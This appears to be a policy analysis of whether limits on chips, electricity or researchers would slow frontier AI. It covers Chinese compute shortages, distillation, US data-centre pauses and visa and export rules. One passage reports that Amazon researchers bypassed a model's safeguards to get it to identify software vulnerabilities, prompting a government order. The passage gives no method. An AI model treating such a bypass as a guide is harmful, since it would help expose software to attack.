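Tang was speaking at a conference in Beijing where several leading Chinese researchers complained about a lack of compute. Lin Junyang, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that American laboratories had 10 to 100 times as much compute as Chinese ones, according to eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026). He said Chinese companies were using the vast majority of theirs to meet daily demand from users, while OpenAI and others were putting huge resources into next-generation research.

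If Lin is right, the gap in research compute is wider than the gap in total compute. Suppose a Chinese developer has a tenth of OpenAI's compute and uses 80% of it to serve users, while OpenAI uses half. The Chinese developer has one twenty-fifth as much left for research as OpenAI. Qian adds in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that the shortage leaves Chinese researchers less free to try new ideas, which also makes it harder for Chinese developers to recruit from American laboratories.

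Speakers at the conference put the chance that a Chinese company would overtake the American leaders within three to five years at under 20%, though researchers have a motive to blame a lag on their equipment. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, was more optimistic. He thought the leading company in three to five years could well be Chinese, provided China made progress in chipmaking and spent more on basic research.

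A leaked transcript gives a rare glimpse of DeepSeek's chip supply. In July 2026 DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, spent about four hours answering investors' questions in private, and the transcript soon circulated online. Bloomberg reported that DeepSeek had paused its next funding round and that Liang was frustrated the discussion had become public. This suggests that the leak was real, but doesn't prove that the transcript is accurate. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Tech Buzz China and Cunningham, 2026) checked the transcript's technical claims against other evidence.

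Liang reportedly said that DeepSeek had been allocated about 16,000 Huawei chips, equal to about 4,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Even if all were 910Cs, which do more arithmetic than the newer 950s, they would equal only about 13,000 H100s. OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. DeepSeek also has Nvidia chips, but the Huawei allocation is a small addition for one of China's best-known developers.

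The Huawei chips may still be enough to serve DeepSeek's customers. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham estimate that the chips could process 11 to 17 trillion tokens (pieces of text) a day if they mostly ran DeepSeek's smaller model, compared with paid demand of 3 to 10 trillion, which excludes the free chatbot. So the leak is better evidence of a compute shortage for training new models than for serving users.

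The most direct sign that the controls have slowed Chinese models is a late November 2026 Reuters report that Zhipu had postponed releases because it had less access to advanced chips. According to Tom's Hardware, tighter US rules on renting chips had also left data centres in the region with spare capacity. But those rules let existing customers keep their access until February 2027, so either suppliers cut Zhipu off early or something else contributed to the delay.

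### The case that the controls failed

Critics of the controls can point to the Chinese model Kimi K3. When it came out, it beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in front-end coding tests run by the evaluator Arena, and Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) described the American lead as nearly erased. Artificial Analysis ranked Kimi K3 third in the world, but by September newer models, all American, had pushed it down to ninth.

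Other critics go further and argue that the controls help China. After DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, Brookings published an argument that chip restrictions may be speeding up Chinese AI by forcing companies to use computing power more efficiently. Chinese developers had found ways to use less of it. DeepSeek reported training V3, the model R1 was built on, in 2.8 million chip-hours, which would have cost about $5.6 million to rent.

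Many recent Chinese models save compute through a design called mixture of experts, which uses only a small part of the model for each piece of text. LongCat 2.0, from the delivery company Meituan, has 1.6 trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) but uses about 48 billion at a time. A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six operations per active parameter per token:

6 × 48 billion parameters × 35 trillion tokens ≈ 1.0 × 10^25 operations

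If every parameter had been active, the same training would have taken 33 times as much compute.

Meituan also says it trained LongCat on more than 50,000 Chinese-made chips. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham find the claim technically plausible, though nobody outside the company can verify it. They estimate that the final training run took about 33 days. If Meituan's claim is true, the controls no longer prevent China from training very large models on its own hardware. China's drive for self-sufficiency began long before the controls, but The Cipher Brief argues that the controls have greatly sped it up.

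However, LongCat performs well below the frontier, and training without Nvidia chips still takes much longer. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham estimate that 50,000 of Huawei's best new chips would need about 49 days to train a model like Kimi K3, while the same number of Nvidia's GB300s could in theory do it in about five. The final training run may also account for a fifth or less of the compute used to develop a model. A company with Chinese chips can finish that run, but it can run far fewer experiments to work out what to train.

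### Did scarcity make Chinese developers efficient?

If the controls caused the efficiency gains, restricting chips would partly defeat itself. The evidence supports only a weak version of that claim.

DeepSeek had fewer chips than its American rivals, but the timing of the controls counts against the strong claim that it made its name while starved of them. It trained V3 on H800s, which Nvidia could legally sell to China until October 2023. Nvidia had complied with the first limits by slowing the connections between these chips, without reducing their processing power. High-Flyer, the hedge fund that owns DeepSeek, already had more than 10,000 of Nvidia's A100s by mid-2022, before the controls began. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* cites an early 2025 estimate by the consulting firm SemiAnalysis that DeepSeek and its parent had about 50,000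 newer Nvidia chips and had spent $1.6 billion on servers. The widely quoted figure of $5.6 million covers only V3's final training run.

DeepSeek's V3 and R1 also continued a long trend towards cheaper training, according to CSIS, which finds that the surprise was that a Chinese laboratory had moved it forward. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) points out that American companies pursue efficiency too, although they face no export controls. Every saving lets them train a better model with the chips they have. High-Flyer had years of practice at making computers run faster, because fractions of a second are worth money in high-frequency trading. That background might have made DeepSeek efficient with or without controls.

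Chip scarcity probably influenced which ways of saving compute Chinese researchers looked for. Several of DeepSeek's techniques are especially useful when the connections between chips are slow, which was the H800's particular weakness. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) finds that Chinese research shifted towards methods that save compute, such as compressing models, after the 2022 controls. Chinese developers also began making far more copies of open language-model software to work on around major US policy announcements. The study shows an association but doesn't prove that the controls caused the shift, since interest in cheaper AI grew everywhere as models became more popular.

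This focus on efficiency may lead to fewer discoveries. Yao, who worked at OpenAI before he joined Tencent, said that Chinese researchers excel at getting the most out of a few chips but are unwilling to take the risks that would define the next approach. Scarcity could explain this caution, since a team that can run only a few experiments will choose those most likely to work. And when Chinese developers publish an efficient method, American developers can use it on many more chips. The efficiency that Chinese companies gained from scarcity may therefore have helped them cope with having fewer chips but not catch up with American companies.

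### What else explains the gap

Several differences between the two countries hide some of the controls' effect, while others exaggerate it.

The controls' effect on Chinese models is hard to see because enforcement was late and leaky. Chinese companies could at first buy near-frontier chips legally, and later obtained many diverted ones. Nvidia's reported sales to China exceeded $9 billion in the year when the A800 and H800 were legal, although that includes chips with little use in AI. Models released in 2024 and early 2025 are therefore better evidence of what the loopholes allowed than of what a strict control would do.

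Learning from American models also hides the effect of the controls. In distillation, a developer trains its model on the answers of a stronger one, gaining some of the benefit of the stronger model's training without paying for it. In September 2026 the FBI and two other US security agencies accused Chinese developers of aggressively distilling American models, according to The Korea Times. Several Chinese laboratories deny that their progress depends on distillation. It could explain why Kimi K3 did so much worse on hacking than in other areas, as The Decoder suggests. A model that learns from another's answers may do well on common questions without acquiring the skill to carry out a long attack.

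Even without access to a rival's model, following takes fewer resources than leading, because a follower can skip most of the leader's failed experiments. OpenAI's o1 showed that a model performs better when it has more time, and so more compute, to work through a problem. Other developers then knew which approach to pursue. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* notes that competing models were bound to appear quickly, although few expected a little-known Chinese startup to be first.

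But attributing the whole lag to the controls would overstate their effect, because Chinese companies would probably have bought fewer chips than American ones even in a free market. They earn far less from AI, and Bloomberg Intelligence expects a price war to keep the Chinese industry unprofitable, possibly until 2030. Chinese laboratories are also smaller. According to Qian, DeepSeek had about a twentieth of Anthropic's headcount at the end of 2025, and China's industry for specialised training data is much less developed than America's.

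The coming months could help to separate some of these causes. Anthropic strengthened its defences against distillation in October 2026, and DeepSeek is reportedly struggling because American companies now hide more of their models' reasoning. Tom's Hardware cites an estimate that the lag could grow to nine months if distillation becomes harder. But the limits on rented chips arrived weeks later, so if Chinese models fall further behind in 2027, either change, or both, could be responsible.

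### What the gap implies for a cut that also hits the leader

China's lag in capability is much shorter than its lag in compute. If the leader's compute grows fourfold a year, a country with a tenth as much is about 20 months behind in compute (log 10 / log 4 = 1.66 years). Chinese models are four to eight months behind in capability.

If every developer lost nine tenths of its chips, the frontier would probably slow by more than China's lag of a few months suggests. Chinese developers had American models to learn from throughout. If everyone had as little compute as China, nobody would be running the larger experiments from which followers learn what works. The Chinese record can't be used to estimate how much more the frontier would slow, because it contains no period in which the leader was also short of chips.

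Even for individual models, training compute seems to explain capability surprisingly poorly. Kimi K2.5, trained with about 5.8 × 10^24 operations, scored 148 on Epoch's index in January 2026. GPT-5 had scored 150 almost six months earlier with an estimated 6.6 × 10^25, or 11 times as much. If algorithms improve three- to tenfold a year, six months of general progress would account for a factor of about 1.7 to 3, leaving a factor of roughly four to seven unexplained. Some of that may be real efficiency, but it could also come from distillation, benchmarks that overstate Kimi's ability, or error in the very rough estimate for GPT-5. Only real efficiency would much help an American developer that lost its chips.

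Suppose instead that a cut affected only the United States, halving the pace of American progress while China, seven months behind, carried on as before. China would catch up after 14 months, when the American frontier was seven months behind schedule, and from then on the frontier would advance at China's pace. The delay would be longer if Chinese developers slowed down once they had nobody to follow. The evidence from the controls does not show how much those developers would slow, which is perhaps its most important gap.

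Extra chips also matter after training, even when benchmark scores are close. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that it is a mistake to focus on whether China's models match America's, because a country with ten times the compute can run ten times as many AI workers. As AI does more of the research, those workers could widen the gap again. Cutting American compute would remove many of them, and China's lag on benchmarks does not measure that effect.

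## Would limits on electricity slow frontier AI?

Chinese developers are short of chips, while American developers have far more but often wait for the electricity to run them. A limit on electricity would therefore affect the companies at the frontier, which US export controls do not restrict. However, the pauses American states tried in 2026 delayed little because they mostly blocked projects still waiting for approval.

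### Why the wait matters more than the price

An AI data centre needs electricity for its AI processors and for the memory, networking and cooling around them. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts the processors' share at about 40%. The operator can install its own generators or connect to the grid. For a grid connection, the local utility has to agree and may first have to build new lines.

Electricity accounts for little of the cost of OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas. Oracle told investors in September 2026 that six of the campus's eight buildings were ready, which Epoch AI converts to 618 megawatts, according to *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase* (Kern, 2026). Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that a typical one-gigawatt (1,000-megawatt) site costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate. The table scales those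 averages down to Abilene.

| Stargate Abilene, six buildings | Rough estimate |
|---|---|
| Power | 618 megawatts |
| AI chips | 200,000, equal to about 500,000 H100s |
| Cost to build and equip | $23.5 billion |
| Yearly cost of that investment, spread over five years | $4.7 billion |
| Yearly operating costs, including electricity | $0.56 billion |
| Operating costs as a share of the yearly total | 11% |

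The chip count assumes Nvidia's GB200 systems, which Epoch AI also uses in its cost model, at 1.2 kilowatts for each AI chip. The count would be higher if the 618 megawatts excludes cooling. Spreading the investment over five years also ignores interest and the fact that buildings last longer than chips. But another estimate gives a similar result. The manufacturer Foxconn expects a one-gigawatt site with Nvidia's newest chips to use $1.3 billion of electricity a year and its hardware to lose six times that much in value, according to Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Data Centers Could Cost $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*. Electricity is then a seventh of the two combined, before counting buildings and staff.

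Doubling the price of electricity would therefore raise Abilene's yearly cost by about a tenth at most. If the chips sat idle for a year, the owner would lose $4.7 billion, more than eight years of operating costs. A developer could avoid some of that loss by ordering chips later, but it would still lose a year of research and sales. This is why developers care far more about how soon they can get power than about its price, as CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* finds. In Northern Virginia, the world's largest data-centre market, the wait for power can be up to seven years. A tax on electricity would do little to slow frontier AI unless it was enormous, but refusing to connect new sites could slow it a lot.

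### Queues for power and equipment

The world's AI data centres had a total power capacity of about 30 gigawatts in late 2025, similar to New York State's peak demand. Data centres of all kinds account for about half of the growth in US electricity demand, according to International Energy Agency figures cited by Quartz (2026). Allianz's *Thinking fast, building slow* forecasts that their share of total US demand will rise from about 5% to 9% by 2030. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

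Data-centre companies typically want a gigawatt of power within two years, but the US power projects that started operating in 2025 had taken a median of five years from their connection request, according to Fortune (2026). Before a plant connects to the grid, the grid operator has to study its effect on the network, and more than 2,060 gigawatts of projects were waiting at the end of 2025. Utilities don't usually connect customers they can't reliably supply, so a data centre may have to wait years for full service or accept a provisional connection.

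Large customers also have a queue to connect to the grid, but its length is a poor measure of real demand. The Texas queue is 474 gigawatts, more than five times the state grid's record demand. The chair of the state's utility commission said that "a lot of that load will not actually come here." Some developers file several requests for the same project, and a 2025 state law requires them to disclose duplicates within Texas and prove that they control a site.

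Equipment shortages also cause delays. Transformers, switchgear and similar parts make up less than 10% of a data centre's cost, but one missing part can halt the whole project, according to a Tom's Hardware report relayed by Slashdot. Gas turbine makers have several years of orders to fill, according to Energy Intelligence's *US Grid Constraints Dent Data Center Demand Outlook*.

Analysts disagree about how much all this slows construction. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reported a February 2026 warning from the research firm Sightline Climate that up to half of the data-centre projects due worldwide that year could be late. Up to 11 gigawatts showed no sign of construction, although a data centre usually takes 12 to 18 months to build. SemiAnalysis replied in June that many such projects had no financing or equipment orders and were never realistic for 2026. This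 explanation is more convincing, because many of the requests in the queues are speculative. It also fits figures from the property firm Cushman & Wakefield, reported in The National's *Democrats’ midterm gains put US data centre boom under pressure* (2026), which show that US capacity under construction rose 48% between December and June.

### The Texas pause

Texas has 88.4 gigawatts of planned data centres, according to *Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America’s Planned Data Centers* (Thomas, 2026). On 3 August 2026 its Republican governor, Greg Abbott, ordered an audit of every data centre seeking a grid connection and paused new approvals. The grid operator, ERCOT, delayed Batch Zero, its review of large connection requests, according to *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause* (Walton, 2026). On 21 September Abbott told the state's environmental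 regulator to stop issuing permits to data centres. This order had no fixed end date, according to *Texas Governor Directs A Halt On Data Center Permitting* (Mondaq, 2026).

The second order closed a loophole, because a developer that builds its own gas plant may not need the grid but does need an air permit. The orders did not apply to sites already running or projects that already had their approvals. Epoch AI estimates that the last two buildings at Abilene came online around 1 November, in the middle of the pause, though Oracle has not confirmed this.

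The permit freeze was also incomplete. Two campaign groups, Public Citizen and FracTracker Alliance, found in October that the regulator was still clearing some construction permits. The regulator said it had suspended these permits, then shut down its automated filing system and made developers apply on paper, according to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*. The groups also reported that the regulator had mailed preliminary approvals for three gas-fired power projects within days of Abbott's order. Abbott's press secretary said no permits had been approved.

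Abbott lost the election on 3 November to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who had predicted that he would lift the pause as soon as voting ended. His office told the regulator on 13 November that ERCOT had finished gathering information on local impacts, and permit reviews resumed by 16 November, according to *Greg Abbott lifts Texas data center pause after Gina Hinojosa win* (Mesa, 2026). The permit freeze had lasted eight weeks. The first new permit seems to have gone to a $24 billion SpaceX data centre.

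ERCOT's hold on new grid connections is still in force. The audit report is due on 10 December, and state regulators plan to discuss it a week later. Hinojosa has promised that when she takes office on 19 January there will be a new moratorium that would last until the legislature passes protections for communities and household bills.

### Pauses in other states

New York was the first state to impose a moratorium. In July 2026 it began a one-year halt on issuing state environmental permits to data centres of 50 megawatts or more, according to Linklaters. Oregon has frozen air and water permits until July 2027. In New Mexico, where Oracle and OpenAI have a 1,400-acre campus called Project Jupiter, the incoming governor plans to pause new projects on her first day, and legislators are discussing a moratorium of about 18 months, according to KRWG's *New Mexico lawmakers draft data center ground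 rules for 2027 session* (2026).

By August more than 100 local governments had banned or restricted data centres, according to McGuireWoods' *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry*. Monterey Park in California voted for a permanent ban, and Longmont in Colorado capped data centres' energy use at 5% of regional grid capacity. In November voters approved nearly every local moratorium on the ballot. In nine states, which have 41% of planned US capacity, the governor or governor-elect has imposed or promised a pause.

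The restrictions are weaker than these numbers suggest. *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan* (Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen, 2026) estimated in September that only 1.5 of the roughly 20 gigawatts of datacenter projects in areas with local restrictions faced any delay. Most of the other projects had legal protection or didn't need the blocked approval until after the pause ended.

Most of the governors also want to change the terms of construction because of concerns about electricity bills, water and noise. Developers can meet such demands by spending money. From January, Virginia will require large customers to sign 14-year contracts and put up as much as $1.5 million per megawatt as security. For a one-gigawatt site, that is up to $1.5 billion, or 4% of the up-front cost. OpenAI or Google can raise that sum much more easily than a speculator with no customer, so the new terms may even shorten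 the queue for frontier developers by deterring speculators.

Developers couldn't avoid a federal moratorium by moving to another state. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed one, the AI Data Center Moratorium Act, in March 2026 (McGuireWoods, 2026). It has little chance of becoming law while President Trump can veto it.

### Why a power limit would mainly affect the United States

If the 30 gigawatts of AI capacity in late 2025 were split between countries in the same proportions as Epoch AI's estimates of AI compute, about 22 were in the United States and 3 in China. China's figure is probably somewhat higher, because Huawei's chips use more electricity for the same computation. A cap of 10 gigawatts on each country would have forced American companies to switch off more than half of their AI capacity, while China could have tripled its own.

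China also generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States, so it could supply a few more gigawatts fairly easily if it had the chips to use them. Cheap power does not make up for weak chips, because even free electricity would cut the yearly cost of a site like Abilene by only about a tenth. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* concludes that the United States can build much more cost-efficient data centres, despite China's cheaper power.

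An American limit on electricity could also undermine the export controls. If American data centres lacked the electricity to run all the chips they had ordered, Nvidia would have more to sell abroad and a stronger reason to lobby for sales to China. Washington would have to keep the controls tight to stop a domestic limit from helping Chinese developers.

### Ways round a limit

On-site gas is the most popular way to avoid the grid. SemiAnalysis expects on-site generation, including gas, to power well over half of new US data centres from 2028, and says the turbine shortage was easier to overcome than many had feared. The cost of a gas plant has tripled in a decade to over $3,000 per kilowatt, but a plant for a one-gigawatt site still costs only about $3 billion, or 8% of Epoch AI's estimate for building and equipping the data centre.

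Few such sites exist yet. Latitude Media reports that BloombergNEF, a research firm, counted 124 gigawatts of announced on-site gas power, with only a small share under construction, and expects most data centres to connect to the grid anyway. The only off-grid site built so far is SpaceX's Colossus 2, which opened quickly partly because it used dozens of gas generators without permits. Chevron has agreed to supply Microsoft with 2.67 gigawatts of off-grid gas power in Texas from 2028, according to UA.News' *SpaceX likely received first permit for a data center in Texas*. On-site gas is therefore a good way to get around a shortage of grid connections, but it would help little if a state refused air permits.

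Developers can also build elsewhere. States with no new regulator and no statewide pause, led by Virginia, Pennsylvania, Arizona and Indiana, hold about half of the expected US capacity that is not yet under construction. Abroad, Gulf states are offering AI developers energy and capital, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), although the Hormuz crisis has made the region riskier. Europe has less to offer, since all its major publicly reported AI data centres together seem to have less computing power than Amazon's New Carlisle campus for Anthropic. Most other countries also build more slowly than the United States, so moving abroad would delay projects. The US government could also block such moves, because it already controls exports of the chips.

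Limits on the size of a site are the easiest to avoid. Thirteen 48-megawatt sites would together match Abilene's 618 megawatts, and each would stay under New York's threshold. Most research compute goes to experiments, many of which are small enough to run at one such site. A large training run is difficult to split across sites, because chips training the same model have to exchange updates to it.

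If training were split across sites, each site would usually hold a copy of the model and process different text. After each step, the sites would exchange their proposed changes to the model's parameters and average them. For a model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, one set of changes is 2 trillion bytes, or 16 trillion bits. One pair of modern optical fibres can carry 10 trillion bits a second, so it could send the set in 1.6 seconds. If a step took 20 seconds, sending a set each way at once would add at most 8% to the training time. Sites could also take many steps between exchanges, so that a much slower link would be enough, though the model may learn less well if they wait too long.

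Google trained its largest Gemini model of 2023 across several data centres, so splitting training between sites works at least for a company with excellent networks. It becomes harder with more sites, because one slow or broken link can hold up all of them. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks, is easier to spread out, because most sites only have to receive the latest model and send back its attempts, which are mainly text. But spreading out the work does not reduce the total electricity it needs, so it would not help against a national cap on electricity use.

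Under a national cap, developers could still switch to more efficient chips or shift power from customers to research.

### How long the delay would be

Nobody seems to have published an estimate of how far a deliberate limit on electricity would delay frontier AI. Epoch AI has modelled how compute growth could slow because of long construction times, but not what would happen if a government withheld power. The closest estimate is of construction delays, in *Democrats Are About To Run 77% Of America’s Data Center Pipeline* (2026) by the energy research firm Rystad Energy. Rystad counts a project as delayed if it starts up at least three months late.

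| What happens in Texas | Capacity delayed |
|---|---|
| No new permit pause | about 1 gigawatt nationwide |
| Pause from January to September 2027 | about 3 gigawatts |
| Same pause, and agencies then take six to eight months to issue approvals | about 7 gigawatts |
| Pauses last a year longer | over 10 gigawatts |

In the last case, the United States would have about 170 gigawatts of data centres at the end of 2029 instead of 177. Rystad expects 49 gigawatts of new capacity across 2029 and 2030, so the 7-gigawatt shortfall equals about three and a half months of construction. The delay to frontier AI would almost certainly be shorter, because the total includes every kind of data centre and frontier developers can outbid most other users for space.

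The forecast is much less certain than the effect of the pause. Rystad expects 121 gigawatts of additions from 2027 through 2030, while Barkin and colleagues expect 62 gigawatts in 2028 alone. If Barkin and colleagues are right, Texas matters more, because it accounts for nearly 30% of their 2028 total. They consider a prolonged permit freeze there the biggest risk to their forecast. They think 2027 is largely safe, because about three quarters of the capacity due that year in the top 20 states is already under construction.

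A national freeze would be far more severe unless it covered only new projects. Thomas counts 56.7 gigawatts of data centres under construction in the United States, nearly twice the capacity of all the world's AI data centres in late 2025. Not all of this capacity is for AI, but a ban that let builders finish these sites would leave frontier developers room to grow for some time.

If the government instead allowed no increase in the power AI uses, and developers had already taken what power they could from other users, compute could grow only through better chips. If each year's chips did 40% more work per watt and developers replaced all their old ones every year, compute would grow 1.4-fold a year instead of fourfold. On a logarithmic scale, that is about a quarter of its former growth. If algorithmic progress slowed by the same proportion, moving from 16-hour tasks to month-long ones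 would take about 56 months instead of 13.5. If algorithms kept improving at their old rate and had supplied half of all progress, the move would take about 22 months.

That would delay American developers by 8 to 42 months. The delay to the world frontier would probably be much shorter, as with a chip cut that affected only the United States, because China could catch up 9 to 18 months into the freeze if it kept its former pace.

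## Would restricting researchers slow frontier AI?

Losing researchers would probably slow frontier AI less than losing chips. American developers rely so heavily on people from abroad that the US government could take away much of their staff through immigration and export rules alone. But those people could then work for a competitor, and AI is taking over some of their work.

### Where frontier researchers come from

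Frontier developers don't publish their employees' nationalities, so the best figures cover people who write leading research papers. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* cites an estimate from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, that about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in July 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated.

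China is the largest foreign source of top AI researchers at US organisations. The Paulson Institute, a US think tank, found that 38% of these researchers in 2022 had graduated from Chinese universities, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*. In 2019, 27% had a first degree from China. Just Security instead describes the 38% as the share of authors at leading conferences who were educated in China, which is hard to reconcile with the institute's finding that nearly half of the authors it sampled in 2022 were of Chinese origin.

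Most Chinese researchers who were already in the United States have stayed. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, traced 100 who worked or studied at US institutions in 2019 and had papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Six years later, 87 were still at US institutions, ten had gone to Chinese ones and three were elsewhere. Of those who stayed, 41 worked for companies and 40 were professors. The sample is small and predates ChatGPT, so it is weak evidence about people who joined the frontier developers more recently.

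Chinese developers depend much less on foreign training. In June 2026 the Hoover Institution updated its study of everyone named on DeepSeek's main technical papers, now 356 people. It found career records for 271 of them, of whom 145 (53.5%) had worked or studied only at Chinese institutions. Another 80 had spent time at a US institution, and most of those are now in China.

DeepSeek's core group may have more foreign experience than its other researchers. Of the 31 people who appear on all seven papers, only ten are known to have spent their whole careers in China. Closing American universities to Chinese students might therefore deprive companies like DeepSeek of some of their most experienced people in future, but it would not affect the majority of their researchers, who never left China.

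### What visa and travel restrictions have done

Stricter US treatment of Chinese researchers seems to have discouraged new arrivals more than it has driven people out. From 2018 the US government restricted some student visas, and officials discussed banning Chinese students altogether. Long delays in renewing visas left some researchers unsure whether they could finish their degrees. Most of the researchers Sheehan and Zhuang traced stayed anyway.

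Chinese institutions' share of the top researchers at NeurIPS, however, rose from 11% in 2019 to 28% in 2022, while the US share fell from 59% to 42%. Sheehan and Zhuang think more of China's best researchers now choose to stay there, though they call the data limited. China also trains more researchers and offers them much better jobs than it used to, so visa policy can't explain the whole shift.

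In September 2025 President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on certain new H-1B visas, which US employers use to hire skilled foreigners. The fee applied mainly to people outside the country, so companies could often avoid it by hiring foreign graduates of American universities. A federal court in Washington upheld the fee that December, but one in Massachusetts struck it down in June 2026 as an unauthorised tax. An appeals court refused to suspend the Massachusetts ruling on 24 July, which made the fee unenforceable, according to National Law Review's *$100,000 H-1B Fee on Hold While Government's Appeal Proceeds* (2026).

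Trump extended the $100,000 fee on H-1B petitions for another year in September 2026, and a California court blocked it again twelve days later. Immigration officials have begun approving some petitions without the fee, according to Hindustan Times' *US starts approving H-1B petitions without Trump's $100,000 fee*, but the government is appealing the ruling. The fee was in force for about ten months, and there seem to be no figures on how many AI researchers it kept out.

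The fee, roughly the price of three Nvidia H200 chips, probably kept few researchers away from the frontier developers, which can easily afford it. It would be a greater burden for startups and universities. The Department of Homeland Security's *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026) proposes a separate charge of $103,265 on every petition that counts towards the annual limit on H-1B visas, including petitions for people with American advanced degrees. That charge would be harder to avoid, but it would still cost a frontier developer very little compared with its chips.

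China has tried both to keep its researchers and to attract foreign ones. In early 2025 the authorities reportedly advised leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers not to travel to the United States, and DeepSeek's parent company reportedly held some employees' passports. In October 2025 China introduced the K visa, which lets young science and technology graduates enter without sponsorship from a Chinese employer. It is unclear how many AI researchers these measures have affected.

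### When Anthropic's foreign staff lost access to its best models

In June 2026 the US government blocked some employees of Anthropic, a frontier developer, from accessing the company's newest models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic on 12 June that it needed a licence to export Mythos 5 or Fable 5. US export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, known as a deemed export. The letter, quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), covered deemed exports and any "foreign person" anywhere in the world.

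The order covered employees as well as customers. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explicitly includes the company's foreign staff. In a second letter, on 26 June, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic would no longer need a licence to let its foreign employees use Mythos 5, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). This exemption confirms that the first letter had applied to them.

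Because Anthropic couldn't quickly check its users' nationalities, it switched off both models for all customers. The Commerce Department withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

The order was meant to stop misuse, after Amazon researchers bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. Foreign employees kept their jobs and could still use Anthropic's other models. The restrictions lasted less than three weeks, too little time to learn much about their effect on research. They also covered fewer people than the 70% figure might suggest. The legal term "foreign person" excludes US citizens and lawful residents, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains, and many foreign-born researchers are one or the other.

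A lasting order of this kind could do more damage. Just Security cites a report that officials had earlier considered barring foreign employees from frontier models, but dropped the idea after companies objected. Each deemed-export licence covers one person, who can't do the controlled work until it arrives. Nationals of some partner countries can work with certain technology without a licence, but Chinese nationals have no comparable exception. Just Security recommends that developers vet employees according to how sensitive their work is, as defence contractors do.

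The courts may not allow such an order. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls it unprecedented to treat access to a model as an export. Harvard Law Review has also published doubts that answering a user's prompt releases the underlying technology. That argument is weaker for employees who work directly with a model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, because they handle the technology itself. An order limited to those employees might therefore survive in court even if one covering customers did not.

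### How much progress depends on the number of staff

The AI Futures Model gives coders a surprisingly small role. It estimates that a hundred times as many coders working in parallel would only double research effort. Extra coders often have to wait for chips to run their experiments, and they duplicate one another's work. The relationship is

research effort ∝ (number of staff)^e

where e is the elasticity of research effort to labour. If a hundredfold increase in staff doubles research effort, e is log 2 / log 100, or about 0.15. Halving the number of coders then leaves 0.5^0.15, or 90%, of research effort, so the developer loses only 10%.

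That figure leaves out the people who decide what to study. With a rough allowance for them, the gain from a hundredfold increase rises to threefold, which makes e about 0.24.

The survey of OpenAI's researchers implies a slightly higher value, about 0.28. The researchers said they would give up 30% of their team's compute or 40% of its headcount to keep their best AI agents. If those two losses would reduce research effort equally, then 0.7^0.4 = 0.6^e, where 0.4 is the elasticity of research effort to compute and e is its elasticity to headcount.

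Anthropic's recent progress suggests that labour may matter even more. Staff reported that AI made them four times as productive, and METR estimated that progress sped up 1.9-fold. If the productivity gain explains the whole speed-up, and progress rises in proportion to research effort, then 4^e = 1.9 and e is about 0.46. If staff overstated the gain, as Cunningham and colleagues suspect, e would be higher. This is the weakest of the four estimates, because the two figures may cover different periods and AI may have helped in other ways, for instance by making better use of compute.

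The table applies each value to a developer that would otherwise take 13.5 months to get from 16-hour tasks to month-long ones. It assumes that half of AI progress comes from better algorithms and that losing staff slows only that half.

| Basis of the estimate | e | Research effort lost if half the staff leave | Delay in months | Delay in months if 70% leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, coders only | 0.15 | 10% | 0.7 | 1.2 |
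| With an allowance for other researchers | 0.24 | 15% | 1.1 | 1.9 |
| OpenAI's staff survey | 0.28 | 18% | 1.3 | 2.3 |
| Anthropic's speed-up | 0.46 | 27% | 2.1 | 3.6 |

Losing even 70% of staff would delay progress by less than four months, if these estimates hold for cuts that large. By the same method, halving the compute available for experiments would reduce research effort by 24%. Staff are as important as experiment compute only under the last of these estimates. A developer that lost chips would also have fewer for training.

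DeepSeek, which had about a twentieth of Anthropic's headcount, offers a rough check. With e between 0.15 and 0.28, a twentieth of the staff would produce 43% to 64% of the research effort, all else equal. A company that small could therefore plausibly stay within months of the frontier, though DeepSeek also had American models to learn from.

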